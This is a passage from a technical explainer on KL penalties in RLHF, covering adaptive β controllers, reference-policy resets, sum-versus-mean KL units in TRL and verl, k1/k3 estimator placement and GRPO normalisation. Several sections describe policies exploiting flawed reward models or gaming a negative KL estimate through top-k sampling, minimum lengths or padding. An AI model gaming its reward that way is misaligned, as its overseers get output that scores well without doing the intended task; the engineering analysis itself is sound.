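For a given β, the term βK is constant, so the policy that maximises L is again π*. In *ARES*, a paper on training models to reason about text and images, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) prove that this policy solves the constrained problem for the right β. Their proof needs the expected reward to be linear in the policy's probabilities, which it is. It also needs the set of policies within K nats of the reference policy to be convex and to contain a policy strictly inside the limit, such as the reference policy itself.

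As β falls from infinity towards zero, the KL divergence of π* from the reference policy rises from zero towards ln(1/p), where p is the probability of the top-scoring replies under the reference policy. Each KL limit between zero and ln(1/p) corresponds to exactly one β. A limit above ln(1/p) does not bind, so its multiplier is zero.

In the two-reply example, the reference policy answers A 90% of the time and B 10%. Suppose B scores one reward unit more than A. A KL limit of 0.51 nats then allows a 50/50 split, and a fixed β of 0.46 produces the same split. A limit above 2.30 nats has no effect, because even a policy that always answers B stays within it.

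With many prompts, the limit applies to the average KL across prompts. All prompts share one β, so the optimal policy drifts furthest from the reference model on the prompts where a nat of KL raises reward the most. A limit of 10 nats would allow a drift of 40 nats on a quarter of the prompts and none on the rest.

The equivalence also treats policies as probability distributions, whereas trainers adjust network weights. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that expected reward is not a concave function of the weights even for very simple policies, so gradient steps may not find the optimum of either problem.

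### When more reward comes within reach

Suppose B's lead over A doubles to two reward units, perhaps because the trainers have replaced the reward model. If β stays at 0.46, the optimal policy answers B 90% of the time, and its divergence rises from 0.51 to 1.76 nats. If the divergence limit stays at 0.51 nats, the optimal policy remains at 50/50, and the β that produces this policy doubles to 0.91.

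A third option is to fix the reward and minimise the drift. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2023. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with a single reward model. The trainers first run PPO without a KL penalty and plot the reward model's scores against those of a gold model to find the score at which over-optimisation begins. They then train a policy to reach that score while staying as close as possible to the reference policy.

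A multiplier μ on the reward turns this into minimising KL(π‖ρ) − μE[r], the usual penalised objective with β = 1/μ. The method and the penalty therefore produce policies from the same family. However, the method's target may be unreliable because the first-stage runs that locate the critical score have no penalty, and a penalised policy may reach the same score with quite different replies.

Normally distributed scores make the three options easy to compare. With standard deviation σ, the optimal policy gains σ²/β in reward and drifts σ²/(2β²) nats. Doubling σ has these effects:

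| Held fixed | β | Reward gain | Sequence KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | unchanged | 4 times as large | 4 times as large |
| KL limit | 2 times as large | 2 times as large | unchanged |
| Reward gain | 4 times as large | unchanged | a quarter |

"Constrained RLHF" often refers to constraints on quantities other than KL. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes variants that set minimum scores on additional preference measures and keep the KL term as an ordinary penalty.

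The argument for a fixed β is that the policy must gain enough reward to offset the penalty for drifting from the reference. At the optimum, the last nat of drift adds exactly β units of reward, and the policy stays near the reference on prompts where there is little reward to gain. The objective also stays the same throughout the run. With a KL target, the controller lowers β for as long as the KL is below target, so even a run with little to learn can drift aimlessly until it reaches the target.

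A limit makes more sense if the main worry is that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy drifts. An error that inflates scores has the same effect on the optimum as a real increase in reachable reward, so a fixed β permits more drift when the reward model is most wrong. In Dandapanthula and colleagues' example, rare bad replies can take over the optimal policy. A limit of 1 nat would cap the share of those replies at 22%, however highly the reward model rated them.

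A KL limit also doesn't depend on the reward's scale, because the β that gives the same KL grows in proportion to the scores. But a limit doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors in the reward. The run that filled its replies with "the" did so despite having a KL target.

### The controller of Ziegler and colleagues

Ziegler and colleagues began adjusting β because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made the models hard to compare. In theory, a given reward and β determine a single KL value at the optimum, so either the runs used different reward models or they had not reached the optimum.

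One of their experiments supports the second explanation. They used a sentiment classifier as a known reward and estimated the best attainable reward at each KL by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and weighting them by exp(r/β). After training on two million continuations, their policies earned much less reward than this optimum at the same KL, but longer training closed most of the gap.

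Their controller updates β in three steps:

1. It takes the measured sequence KL, subtracts the target and divides by the target. A KL of 11 nats against a target of 10 gives an error of 0.1.
2. It clips the error to the range from −0.2 to 0.2.
3. It multiplies β by 1 plus 0.1 times the clipped error. The factor 0.1 is the controller's gain.

β can therefore change by at most 2% per update, and it needs 35 updates to double. When the KL is within 20% of the target, the response is proportional, so a KL 5% too high raises β by 0.5%. The clipping keeps one unusual batch from moving β far.

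The KL target was 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 nats for vivid description. It was 8 nats in another experiment, which tested how many labels a smaller model needed. These are totals for 24-token continuations, so they amount to 0.42, 0.25 and 0.33 nats per token. The same paper's summarization experiments used a constant β.

The reference policy in the style tasks was the language model at a temperature of 0.7, which shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. Dividing the logits by 0.7 widens the gap between any two tokens' log-probabilities by 43%. An unusual word therefore uses up more of the 10 nats than it would with the unmodified model as the reference.

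### Overshoot at the start of a run

At the start, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so the KL is zero and the clipped error is −0.2. β then falls by 2% per update until the KL comes within 20% of the target, which lowers β by 43% if it takes 28 updates and by 98% if it takes 200. Either way, by the time the KL reaches the target, β may be too low to hold it there.

A small simulation illustrates this. It assumes that scores under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, so a fully trained policy would settle at a KL of 1/(2β²) nats. Each update moves the KL 2% of the way towards that level. The simulation starts with β at 0.224, which matches the target of 10 nats, so the best course would be to leave β unchanged.

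| Update | β under the controller | KL under the controller (nats) | KL with β fixed at 0.224 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.224 | 0 | 0 |
| 28 | 0.127 | 8.3 | 4.3 |
| 55 | 0.183 | 15.2 | 6.7 |
| 99 | 0.387 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| 130 | 0.250 | 7.7 | 9.3 |

The KL reaches the target much sooner with the controller than with the fixed β, but it then overshoots to 15.2 nats. β falls to a minimum of 0.122 after 32 updates and can then rise by only 2% per update. By the time the KL is back at 10 nats, β is far above the value that matches that KL, so the KL falls to 7.7 nats. Once the swings are small, each one is about 40% smaller than the one before.

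The overshoot happens because log β is the running total of all past errors. After a long stretch of errors in one direction, it takes time for errors in the other direction to cancel that total. Ziegler and colleagues call the rule a proportional controller because each change in log β is proportional to the error, but engineers call this integral control.

The style runs lasted about 1,950 updates, long enough for such swings to die out, but a run of a hundred updates could end in the middle of one. Even in a long run, a policy that starts exploiting a flaw in the reward model at 15 nats may keep doing so after the KL returns to 10 nats, because the target sets only the amount of drift. Trainers can avoid the initial slide by holding β constant until the KL first approaches the target, but only if the starting β is low enough for the KL to get there.

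### Other rules for adjusting β

The KL variant of PPO from Schulman and colleagues changes β in larger steps than Ziegler's controller, which takes 35 updates to double or halve it. After each policy update, β doubles if the measured KL is more than 1.5 times the target, halves if it is below the target divided by 1.5, and otherwise stays the same.

PPO's rule tracks divergence from the previous iterate, which resets to zero with each batch and responds to β at once. The other rule tracks drift from a fixed reference policy, which builds up over many batches and responds slowly. If trainers applied PPO's doubling and halving rule to this drift, ten updates with a low KL at the start of a run would cut β by a factor of about 1,000.

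Chen and colleagues derive their rule from the constraint problem. They alternate between improving the policy at the current multiplier and adjusting the multiplier, a method known as dual ascent. Each adjustment multiplies it by

1 + α(KL/K − 1),

where α is a step size, and then keeps it between a floor and a ceiling. KL/K − 1 is the same relative error that Ziegler and colleagues use. The main difference is that one rule clips the error and the other clips the multiplier, so the derivation also gives the older rule a rationale.

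Chen and colleagues state that the multiplier converges to its correct value if α shrinks over time in a prescribed way and the measurements are not too noisy. A constant α, like the 0.1 in Ziegler's rule, does not meet the first condition. Dual ascent also works best when the policy is near its optimum for each multiplier. The simulation above shows what can happen when the policy lags.

In ARES, easy and hard problems have separate KL targets. The model attempts each problem eight times. Six or more correct answers make a problem easy, two or fewer make it hard, and the rest are medium. Each group has its own multiplier, so drift on one group doesn't count against another group's target. Where the model is uncertain over several consecutive tokens, the penalty is lower, to encourage exploration. The controller leaves those tokens out when it compares drift with the targets, because their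 discounted KL would make the drift look smaller than it is.

The proof also concerns the sequence KL, while the training code averages the KL over tokens. The target therefore permits more total drift for longer responses.

Adding the whole KL scheme to a GRPO baseline raised average accuracy on four visual mathematics benchmarks from 53.4% to 54.7%. This comparison does not isolate the controller's effect, because the scheme also changes the penalty on each token's drift.

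Chen and colleagues call the limit a "thinking budget" because a cap on KL also caps how much longer the replies can become. The cap on length can be very loose. If reply lengths under the reference policy follow an exponential distribution, a limit of 1 nat allows the average length to triple.

Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, uses a PID controller, a standard design in engineering, to train an agent that works with images and video. The initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative: the controller responds to the current error, to the sum of past errors and to the latest change in the error. Each update multiplies β by

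1 + 0.30e + 0.05I + 0.10Δe,

where e is the error, I is the sum of errors and Δe is the latest change. The target is a mean per-token KL of 0.15 nats, with an acceptable range of 0.10 to 0.20. β stays between 0.001 and 100, and I between −5 and 5.

Zhou reports that this design settles faster and overshoots less than a purely proportional one when the data shift. The derivative term plausibly explains this, because it raises β while the KL is still climbing towards the target. The proportional term alone is equivalent to Ziegler's rule at three times the strength and without the clipped error. Because the rule multiplies β, this term already accumulates errors, and the integral term accumulates them a second time.

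At the start of a run, this makes the rule change β much faster. If the controller measures errors relative to the target, as Zhou suggests for use across different models, and the KL stays near zero, β falls about a thousandfold in ten updates unless it reaches its floor first. Zhou switches off the derivative term for the first 100 steps, so it cannot slow this fall. Zhou also smooths the KL measurements, which delays the controller's response when the KL rises.

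The agent later continues to learn while in use. Over 8,000 steps of this phase, its per-token KL stayed within the range, with a median of 0.16 nats and a 95th percentile of 0.19. But the reference policy in this phase is a slowly moving average of the trained policy, so the KL measures the policy's distance from its own recent past and does not bound its distance from the supervised model.

Every rule in this group steers towards a target and can overshoot it, so a hard KL limit requires a different mechanism. Cohen and colleagues, for example, build the KL budget into the policy itself.

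### Resetting the reference policy

A moving average shifts the reference policy a little at each step, while a reference reset replaces it all at once with a recent copy of the trained policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives how a reset affects the optimum, as do Huang and colleagues.

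If training finds the exact optimum, the first round ends at

π₁ ∝ ρ exp(r/β).

After a reset, π₁ is the reference policy, so the second round ends at

π₂ ∝ π₁ exp(r/β) ∝ ρ exp(2r/β).

Each further round adds another r/β to the exponent. After n rounds,

πₙ ∝ ρ exp(nr/β),

which is the optimum of a single round at β/n. Five rounds at β = 0.3 are thus equivalent to one round at 0.06. If the reward changes between rounds, the exponent becomes the sum of the successive rewards divided by β, so an earlier reward model continues to influence the result after the trainers have replaced it.

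Resetting the reference policy can make the drift look small. If scores are normally distributed with σ = 1, and β = 0.5, the policy ends each round 2 nats from that round's reference policy. After ten rounds, the effective β is 0.05 and the policy is 200 nats from the original. A log that records only the KL divergence from the current reference policy would still show 2 nats at the end of each round.

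With verifiable rewards, the optimal policy stays within ln(1/p) nats of the original policy, no matter how many resets there are. Drift unrelated to the reward is not bounded this way, and each reset removes the penalty on the drift accumulated so far.

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) periodically resets the reference policy during long training runs on verifiable rewards. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that training against a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL comes to dominate the objective. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports the same problem and periodically copies the current policy into the reference, resetting the optimizer state at the same time. Between resets, the KL penalty stays in place because it helps maintain varied outputs and limits overfitting to spurious rewards.

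Training may stall because the policy has reached the optimum for a given β, where the gradients of the reward and the penalty cancel. If that were the whole explanation, lowering β would work as well as resetting the reference policy. But with verifiable rewards the optimum is usually only a few nats from the reference, so a KL term large enough to dominate the objective probably reflects drift that the reward did not require. Resetting the reference policy removes the penalty for that drift.

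Huang and colleagues offer another reason to prefer resets over a lower β. They construct a problem with a single prompt for which the reference policy needs, on average, at most six attempts to produce the best reply. Standard policy-gradient training raises the average reward but drives the probability of the best reply almost to zero. This can happen because the gradient's effect on each reply is proportional to that reply's current probability, so a common reply that is good but not the best can gain probability faster than the best one and displace it. The number of steps needed to recover then grows exponentially with 1/√ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall in reward.

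A KL penalty towards the original policy does not prevent this at any β. The policy can get within ε of the best reward only if β is about as small as ε, and a penalty that weak has little effect until the probability of the best reply has fallen almost to zero.

With resets, β can stay high. Each round's target is close to the current policy and so easier to reach, and the improvements add up. If every round reaches its exact optimum, the shortfall in reward after n rounds is at most (β ln C)/n, where C is the average number of attempts the original policy needs to produce a best reply. With C = 6 and β = 1, 18 rounds bring the policy within 0.1 of the best reward.

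Huang and colleagues prove that inexact rounds also work if each gets close enough to its target. For a simplified version of PPO with fixed features and no clipping, the number of gradient steps grows roughly as 1/ε³. The exponential failure comes from a problem designed to produce it. It shows that a fixed reference policy can stall training, but not how often this happens with real language models. Huang and colleagues expect it to happen in practice. They also count the methods behind the Kimi family of large language models as implicit resets, because those methods fit the log-ratio between the new policy and the most recent one to the reward.

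Ackermann and colleagues tested the equivalence between resets and a lower β on summaries of Reddit posts, using a large gold reward model in place of human judges. They compared training at β = 0.3 with a reset every 200 steps to training at a constant β of 0.06 without resets. After 1,200 steps, the two had similar proxy rewards, as the derivation predicts, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

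Tuning β did not close the gap between keeping the reference policy fixed and resetting it. For a Pythia model with one billion parameters, the gold model preferred 62.2% of the summaries to the reference summaries with a fixed reference policy and 78.1% with resets. Resets added about 8 percentage points for a larger Pythia model and 16 for a small Qwen model, but a larger Qwen model did no better with them. Another test kept the original reference policy and divided β by i in round i, which gives the same optimum as resets in every round. This schedule did better than a constant β but not as well as resets.

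They attribute this to long rounds reaching flatter regions, where small weight changes barely affect the score and the reward model is more accurate. In their runs, the gradient shrank late in each round, after the reward had levelled off, and the reward model's error fell with it. A reset then holds the policy near the region reached in the last round, while a lower β with the old reference policy does not. Longer rounds gave better results but needed many more steps, which fits this account.

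The advantage did not carry over to the general instructions in AlpacaFarm, where GPT-4.1 Nano compared the trained models' replies with reference replies. Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons when trained with resets, and 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% when trained with an ordinary KL penalty.

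## What training code measures and penalises

A KL target of 6 nats is a tight limit if the training code compares it with the total KL per reply, but hardly a limit if the code compares it with the mean KL per token. The code also determines how the penalty affects the policy's weights. Under one available setting, this effect averages to zero, and under another, the penalty can push the policy away from the reference policy.

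### Sum or mean

*The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes Hugging Face's reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 code for the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues. It illustrates the penalty with the prompt "usually" and the three-token reply ", he would". The reference policy's log-probabilities for the three tokens are −3.32, −5.00 and −3.87. After a gradient step, the trained policy's might be −3.65, −5.04 and −3.23, so the log-ratios are −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64. They add up to 0.26 nats and average 0.09.

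The penalty multiplies each log-ratio by β, initially 0.15, and subtracts the result from that token's reward. The last token also receives the reward model's score, here 0.4. The three rewards are then 0.05, 0.006 and 0.305, which add up to 0.36, the score minus 0.15 × 0.26. (The printed example adds the β terms instead of subtracting them, which would reward drift.)

In this scheme the penalty is always a sum over tokens, because PPO adds up the rewards of all the tokens in a response. An adaptive controller compares its target with a separately measured KL, which could be a sum or a mean.

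OpenAI's controller takes the measured KL as an input, and Ziegler and colleagues define its target as a total over the whole reply. In the style tasks, using the per-token mean instead would have changed only the scale of the target. The sampler always generated exactly 24 tokens, even if it produced an end-of-text token earlier, so the total was always 24 times the mean. When replies vary in length, no constant factor converts one into the other.

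The older PPO trainer in TRL, Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library, sums the log-ratios of each reply's tokens, leaving out the prompt and padding. It then averages these sums over the batch and passes the result to the controller, whose target is therefore in nats per reply.

Two other open-source libraries, RL4LMs and verl, leave the unit to the code that calls the controller. In both, the controller compares its target with whatever KL value it receives. A built-in test in RL4LMs uses a target of 0.1, which would be plausible as a per-token mean and extremely strict as a total, but a test value does not establish the unit. For the meaning of the target, verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* refers users to the controller's source, which describes the measured value only as "Current KL divergence value". Anyone who copies a target from TRL into either library should check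 whether the calling code supplies a total or a mean, because with a mean the same number permits T times as much total drift.

### Defaults, and what 6 nats means

Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation for TRL 0.11.4 gives defaults close to those in OpenAI's code. The current version of the page no longer lists an adaptive controller.

| Code | β | KL target | Horizon | Unit of the target |
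|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 0.15 at the start | 6 | 10,000 | nats per reply |
| TRL 0.11.4 | 0.2 at the start | 6 | 10,000 | nats per reply |
| RL4LMs controller | no default | no default | none; gain fixed at 0.1 | depends on the calling code |
| verl | 0.001 | no documented default | no documented default | depends on the calling code |
| TRL, current | 0.05 throughout | no controller | no controller | no controller |

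The OpenAI row shows the settings that Hugging Face lists for both style tasks, although the paper reports a target of 10 nats for positive sentiment. In verl, the KL penalty is off by default in both the reward and the loss, so the 0.001 applies only if the user turns it on in one of them.

The horizon sets how fast β can change. At each update, the controller's gain is the number of replies in the batch divided by the horizon. With 1,024 replies and a horizon of 10,000, the gain is about 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues report. TRL 0.11.4 has a default batch of 128 replies, so at the same horizon its gain is about 0.013 and β can change by at most about 0.26% per update. At that rate, β takes about 271 updates to double, compared with 35 for the larger batch. Both amount to roughly 35,000 replies.

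The default run in that version of TRL is shorter, at 157 updates, because Hugging Face's configuration file divides 20,000 steps by the batch size. On a single process, β can rise by at most 49% or fall by at most 33% in that time. Adaptive control is on by default, but a default run behaves much as it would with a fixed β.

A target of 6 nats comes from replies of 24 tokens, and its effect on longer replies depends on the unit:

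| Reply length | Drift per token if 6 nats is the total | Total drift if 6 nats is the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 24 tokens | 0.25 nats | 144 nats |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.006 nats | 6,000 nats |

A target of 6 nats is very strict if it applies to the total KL of a 1,000-token reply. The style shift of 0.01 nats per token from the earlier example adds up to 10 nats, so the controller would raise β to reverse it. If the target applies to the mean KL per token, it is so loose that the controller would lower β at nearly every update until the penalty had almost disappeared. Even the over-optimised summaries of Stiennon and colleagues, which were barely English, had drifted by just over 5 nats per token. To allow the same drift per token as in the style tasks, a trainer would need a target of 250 nats for the total or 0.25 nats for the mean.

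What a rule of thumb for total KL implies per token also depends on response length. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* advises keeping the KL between 0 and 10, and its recommended generation settings cap replies at 32 tokens. A KL of 10 nats averages 0.31 nats per token over 32 tokens and 0.01 over 1,000.

The setting name "target_kl" means different things in TRL and verl. In verl, it is the controller's target. In TRL 0.11.4, the controller's target is called "target" and is 6 nats per reply, while "target_kl", 1 nat by default, is the threshold for an optional early stop. The early stop ends a round of PPO updates when the policy has moved too far from the previous iterate, measured as a mean per token.

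The logs also mix units. The older TRL trainer reports the KL as a total per reply but the penalty as a mean per token. If a 24-token reply has a KL of 6 nats and β is 0.2, the penalty totals 1.2 reward units, but the trainer logs −0.05 per token. The current version reports β times the summed KL, so penalty figures from the two versions are not comparable.

Hugging Face's current trainer, now in an experimental part of the library, holds β at 0.05. The bound derived earlier then limits the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model to 20 nats per unit of reward gained, regardless of reply length.

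A run can also miss its KL target because of details unrelated to the penalty. OpenAI's code used the TensorFlow version of Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant. In PyTorch's version, the same constant has much less effect early in training, so the first updates are larger. Hugging Face found that after two epochs the average change in log-probability was 1.7 times as large with PyTorch's version, and PPO clipped 4.4 times as many probability ratios. When they used PyTorch's version to train GPT-2 XL for positive sentiment, the KL in one run reached 17.5 nats against a target of 6.

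### Two estimators, two placements

The penalty needs an estimate of the KL divergence from sampled tokens, and trainers commonly use one of two formulas. For a token that the policy sampled, let r be the reference policy's probability divided by the trained policy's. Then

k1 = −log r,

k3 = r − 1 − log r.

The k1 estimator is the log-ratio itself. If the tokens come from the trained policy, and that policy gives some probability to every token the reference policy can produce, then r averages to 1 and both estimators average to the KL divergence. But k3 is never negative and often varies less than k1.

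In the two-reply example, the reference policy gives reply A 90% of the time and B 10%, and the trained policy gives each half the time. For A, k1 is −0.59 and k3 is 0.21. For B, k1 is 1.61 and k3 is 0.81. Under the trained policy, k1 and k3 both average 0.51 nats.

TRL 0.11.4 also offers the absolute log-ratio, which averages 1.10 in this example, and half the squared log-ratio (k2), which averages 0.73. Neither equals the KL divergence. TRL passes the chosen quantity to the controller, so changing this setting also changes the quantity that the controller's target refers to.

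The estimate can enter training in two places. With an in-reward penalty, the code subtracts β times the estimate from the reward and treats it as a fixed number. With an in-loss penalty, the code adds β times the estimate to the loss and differentiates it with respect to the policy's weights. The correct gradient has a part for each:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π(y)],

where k is the estimate for the whole reply y. A change in the weights alters the estimate for a given reply, which is the first term, and alters how often the policy writes that reply, which is the second. An in-loss penalty supplies only the first term, because automatic differentiation does not pass through the sampling step. An in-reward penalty supplies only the second.

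For k1 in the loss, the remaining term is zero on average. The reference policy's log-probability does not depend on the weights being trained, so ∇k1 is simply ∇log π. Averaging that over the policy's own samples gives

Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0,

since the probabilities always add up to one. The reference policy has dropped out of the calculation, so it cannot pull the policy towards itself, whatever β is. Individual batches still give nonzero gradients, and a larger β amplifies that noise.

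Because this term vanishes, putting k1 in the reward gives the full correct gradient. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), Tang and Munos had already shown this in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* and found that some other common choices give biased gradients. Shah and colleagues analysed all four combinations of estimator (k1 or k3) and placement, then trained language models with each.

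The two-reply example shows how the four differ. Suppose a single weight sets the log-odds of B. A positive gradient means the penalty makes B less likely, which moves the policy back towards the reference policy's 10%.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient with B at 50% | Average gradient with B at 99% | On-policy training by Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.55 | 0.07 | stable |
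| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in the reward | 0.15 | −0.82 | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | 0.40 | 0.89 | stable |

With k3 in the loss, the gradient at each token is that of the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(ρ‖π). The log therefore shows an estimate of KL(π‖ρ) while training reduces KL(ρ‖π). KL(ρ‖π) heavily penalises a policy that abandons what the reference policy usually does, which is why the gradient is large when A has almost disappeared. The earlier limit on the optimal policy's drift, the gain in reward divided by β, does not apply here because it depends on training minimising KL(π‖ρ).

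With k3 in the reward, the gradient changes sign once the policy's probability of B passes about 73%. At 99%, the policy seldom writes A, but each A has an estimate of 84.5, compared with 1.4 for each B. The penalty therefore trains the policy to avoid A, the reply the reference policy is more likely to write, and this effect gets stronger as the policy drifts further from the reference.

Using k3 in both places restores the correct gradient, because 0.15 and 0.40 add up to 0.55. verl offers another fix, indicated by a plus sign after the estimator's name. With "k3+", the code reports the value of k3 but differentiates k2, whose gradient is the log-ratio times ∇log π. But like the position-by-position gradient described earlier, this gradient leaves out a token's effect on the divergence at later positions.

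### Training with each combination

Shah and colleagues first checked the gradients on a toy model that generates binary sequences, for which they could compute the exact gradient. Over 200 trials with 1,000 sequences each, only k1 in the reward had low bias, and k3 in the reward had the highest.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. They tried β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, with the initial model as the reference policy. The models wrote five replies per problem, each at most 1,024 tokens long. To compute each reply's advantage, they subtracted the average reward of the other four replies from its reward, without dividing by a standard deviation.

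With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, but the paper's text and one of its captions give different results for the values in between. Where training was stable, the results resembled those of training without a penalty, as expected, because the k1 term's gradient averages zero. Shah and colleagues suggest that noise from this term caused the instability. If the noise grew steadily with β, it should have done the least damage at 0.05, but Llama was unstable there, so its results fit this explanation only loosely.

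With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at all four values of β. The other two combinations trained stably, and a lower β gave higher accuracy in both.

Shah and colleagues found that, at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward outperformed k3 in the loss on every test. For Qwen, the average relative improvement was 6.2% on two mathematics tests and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the improvement was larger on mathematics (15.9%) than on science (3.7%).

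They attribute the advantage to the correct gradient, but some of it may come from penalty strength alone. Weaker penalties gave better results throughout, and k3 in the loss may be the stronger penalty at the same β. In the two-reply example, it pulls about 13 times as hard as k1 in the reward when B's probability is 99%, though somewhat less hard than k1 at 50%. In the Qwen runs, KL(ρ‖π) stayed lower with k3 in the loss. Comparing the two at equal drift, with β tuned separately for each, would test whether strength explains some of the gap.

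A further experiment trained Qwen for 150 steps at β = 0.1 with estimators in both the reward and the loss. All three versions with correct gradients (k1 in the reward, k1 in both places and k3 in both places) beat k3 in the loss alone, and k3 in both places did best on science questions. The choice of estimator therefore doesn't explain the weaker results of k3 in the loss. A difference in the penalty's strength still could, because the three correct versions all exert the same average pull.

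Qwen3-4B-Instruct performed best without a KL penalty when trained on a code-reasoning task, in which it predicted a program's outputs or inputs without running it. The runs with a penalty used β = 0.1, and all replies were limited to 4,096 tokens. Adding k1 to the loss or k3 to the reward again tended to reduce performance.

The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, in which one set of processors generates replies while another updates the policy. The replies then come from an outdated policy, and none of the four combinations gives an exactly correct gradient. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with β at 0.005, replies of up to 4,096 tokens and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where a higher level allows more outdated replies. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in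 the reward or no penalty.

Qwen2.5-7B behaved the same way on MATH at an asynchrony level of 10, and k1 in the reward again gave the better final model. The penalty helped in these runs even though a checker supplied the reward, so its benefit did not depend on stopping the policy from exploiting a flawed reward model. Shah and colleagues add that regularly resetting the reference model can also close the gap between runs with and without a penalty.

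To put k1 in the reward, users of OpenRLHF, another open-source library, should leave its KL loss option unset and select k1, according to Shah and colleagues. Users of verl should switch on the in-reward penalty and select the estimator called "kl". In both libraries, these settings determine the estimator and its placement but not the unit of a KL target.

### GRPO's two divisions

GRPO in its original form puts k3 in the loss, divides each reply's loss by the reply's length, and divides each advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. The division by length looks like a switch from summed to mean KL, but it applies to the reward term as well. Leaving out PPO's clipping, the update from a reply of T tokens with advantage A is

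(1/T) Σₜ [A ∇log π(yₜ|sₜ) − β ∇k3ₜ].

GRPO's factor of 1/T multiplies both the reward and penalty terms, so their balance is the same as with a summed penalty. A mean-KL penalty would divide only the penalty by T. For a 1,000-token reply with 10 nats of drift and β at 0.02, the penalty weighed against the advantage is 0.2 in GRPO but would be 0.0002 with a mean-KL penalty.

Dividing each reply's loss by its length gives a token in a 1,000-token reply a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token reply, for both reward and penalty. By default, verl averages policy losses over all the tokens in a batch, which gives every token the same weight. Shah and colleagues also normalised their loss this way.

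If the KL penalty is in the loss, dividing by the standard deviation, σ, affects only the reward term. The update then balances (reward − group mean)/σ against β times the KL. Multiplying both terms by σ returns the reward to its original units and makes the effective KL coefficient βσ.

For rewards of 0 and 1, σ depends on how many replies in the group are correct. In a group of 16, it is 0.52 if eight are correct and 0.25 if only one is. With β at 0.001, the effective coefficient is about 0.0005 in the first case and 0.00025 in the second. GRPO's effective penalty on drift is therefore about half as large on problems that the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right as on problems it gets right half the time. If all 16 replies have the same reward, every advantage is zero and only the penalty contributes to the gradient.

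When the KL penalty is part of the reward, verl's GRPO code includes it in the sum of per-token rewards before subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation σ. The division then scales reward and penalty equally, so β keeps its usual meaning as long as the replies have different scores.

When all the replies in a group have the same score, their rewards differ only by the penalty, and dividing by the group's standard deviation, σ, magnifies those differences. Suppose all 16 replies are wrong and their summed log-ratios have a standard deviation of 2 nats. At β = 0.001, σ is 0.002 reward units, and dividing by it makes the advantages as large as on a problem where half the answers are correct. The penalty's strength therefore doesn't depend on β when all scores are equal, unless β is so small that σ approaches the 0.000001 that verl adds to prevent division by zero.

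Dr. GRPO, the variant that Shah and colleagues used for Countdown, omits the division by σ. An in-loss β then has the same unit as an in-reward β, and problems without reward differences get no extra weight.

### Negative and clipped estimates

KL divergence cannot be negative, but a batch average of k1 can be. Small negative values may be sampling noise, but large or persistent ones usually mean that the tokens were not sampled from the distribution whose probabilities the code recorded.

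Hugging Face lists top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most likely tokens, as one cause of negative KL estimates. Suppose the reference policy gives the most likely token a probability of 90% at every position, the trained policy gives it 50%, and the sampler always picks it. Every log-ratio is then −0.59, even though the policy has moved away from the reference. Ordinary sampling would also pick other tokens, whose positive log-ratios would outweigh the negative ones on average.

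A negative KL estimate turns the penalty into a bonus. In this example, a 1,000-token reply has a measured KL of −588 nats, so at β = 0.2 the policy gains 118 reward units. A policy can often learn to exploit such a mismatch more easily than the task, and the possible bonus grows with reply length.

A policy can exploit a minimum reply length in a similar way. Until the reply reaches the minimum, the sampler ignores the end-of-text token. A policy that puts most of its probability on that token gives the tokens actually sampled very low probabilities, and so very negative log-ratios. A discussion on Hugging Face's forum, *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, describes a similar problem with padding. When a batch contains replies of different lengths, the code pads the shorter ones. If it counts the padding tokens in the penalty, the policy can collect a bonus by making them improbable.

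Hugging Face recommends sampling from the full distribution with no minimum length. Its older trainer also warns the user when the average KL per reply falls below −1 nat. An adaptive controller responds only indirectly, by lowering β as it would for any KL below the target. In one case in RL4LMs's built-in test, the target is 0.1, the measured KL is −0.2, and β falls from 0.1 to 0.098. This slightly reduces the bonus from negative KL, but it also weakens the penalty on real drift.

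Switching to k3 removes the bonus, since k3 is never negative, but it also removes the warning sign that the sampler and the recorded probabilities disagree. In the top-k example, k3 is 0.21 per token, which looks ordinary.

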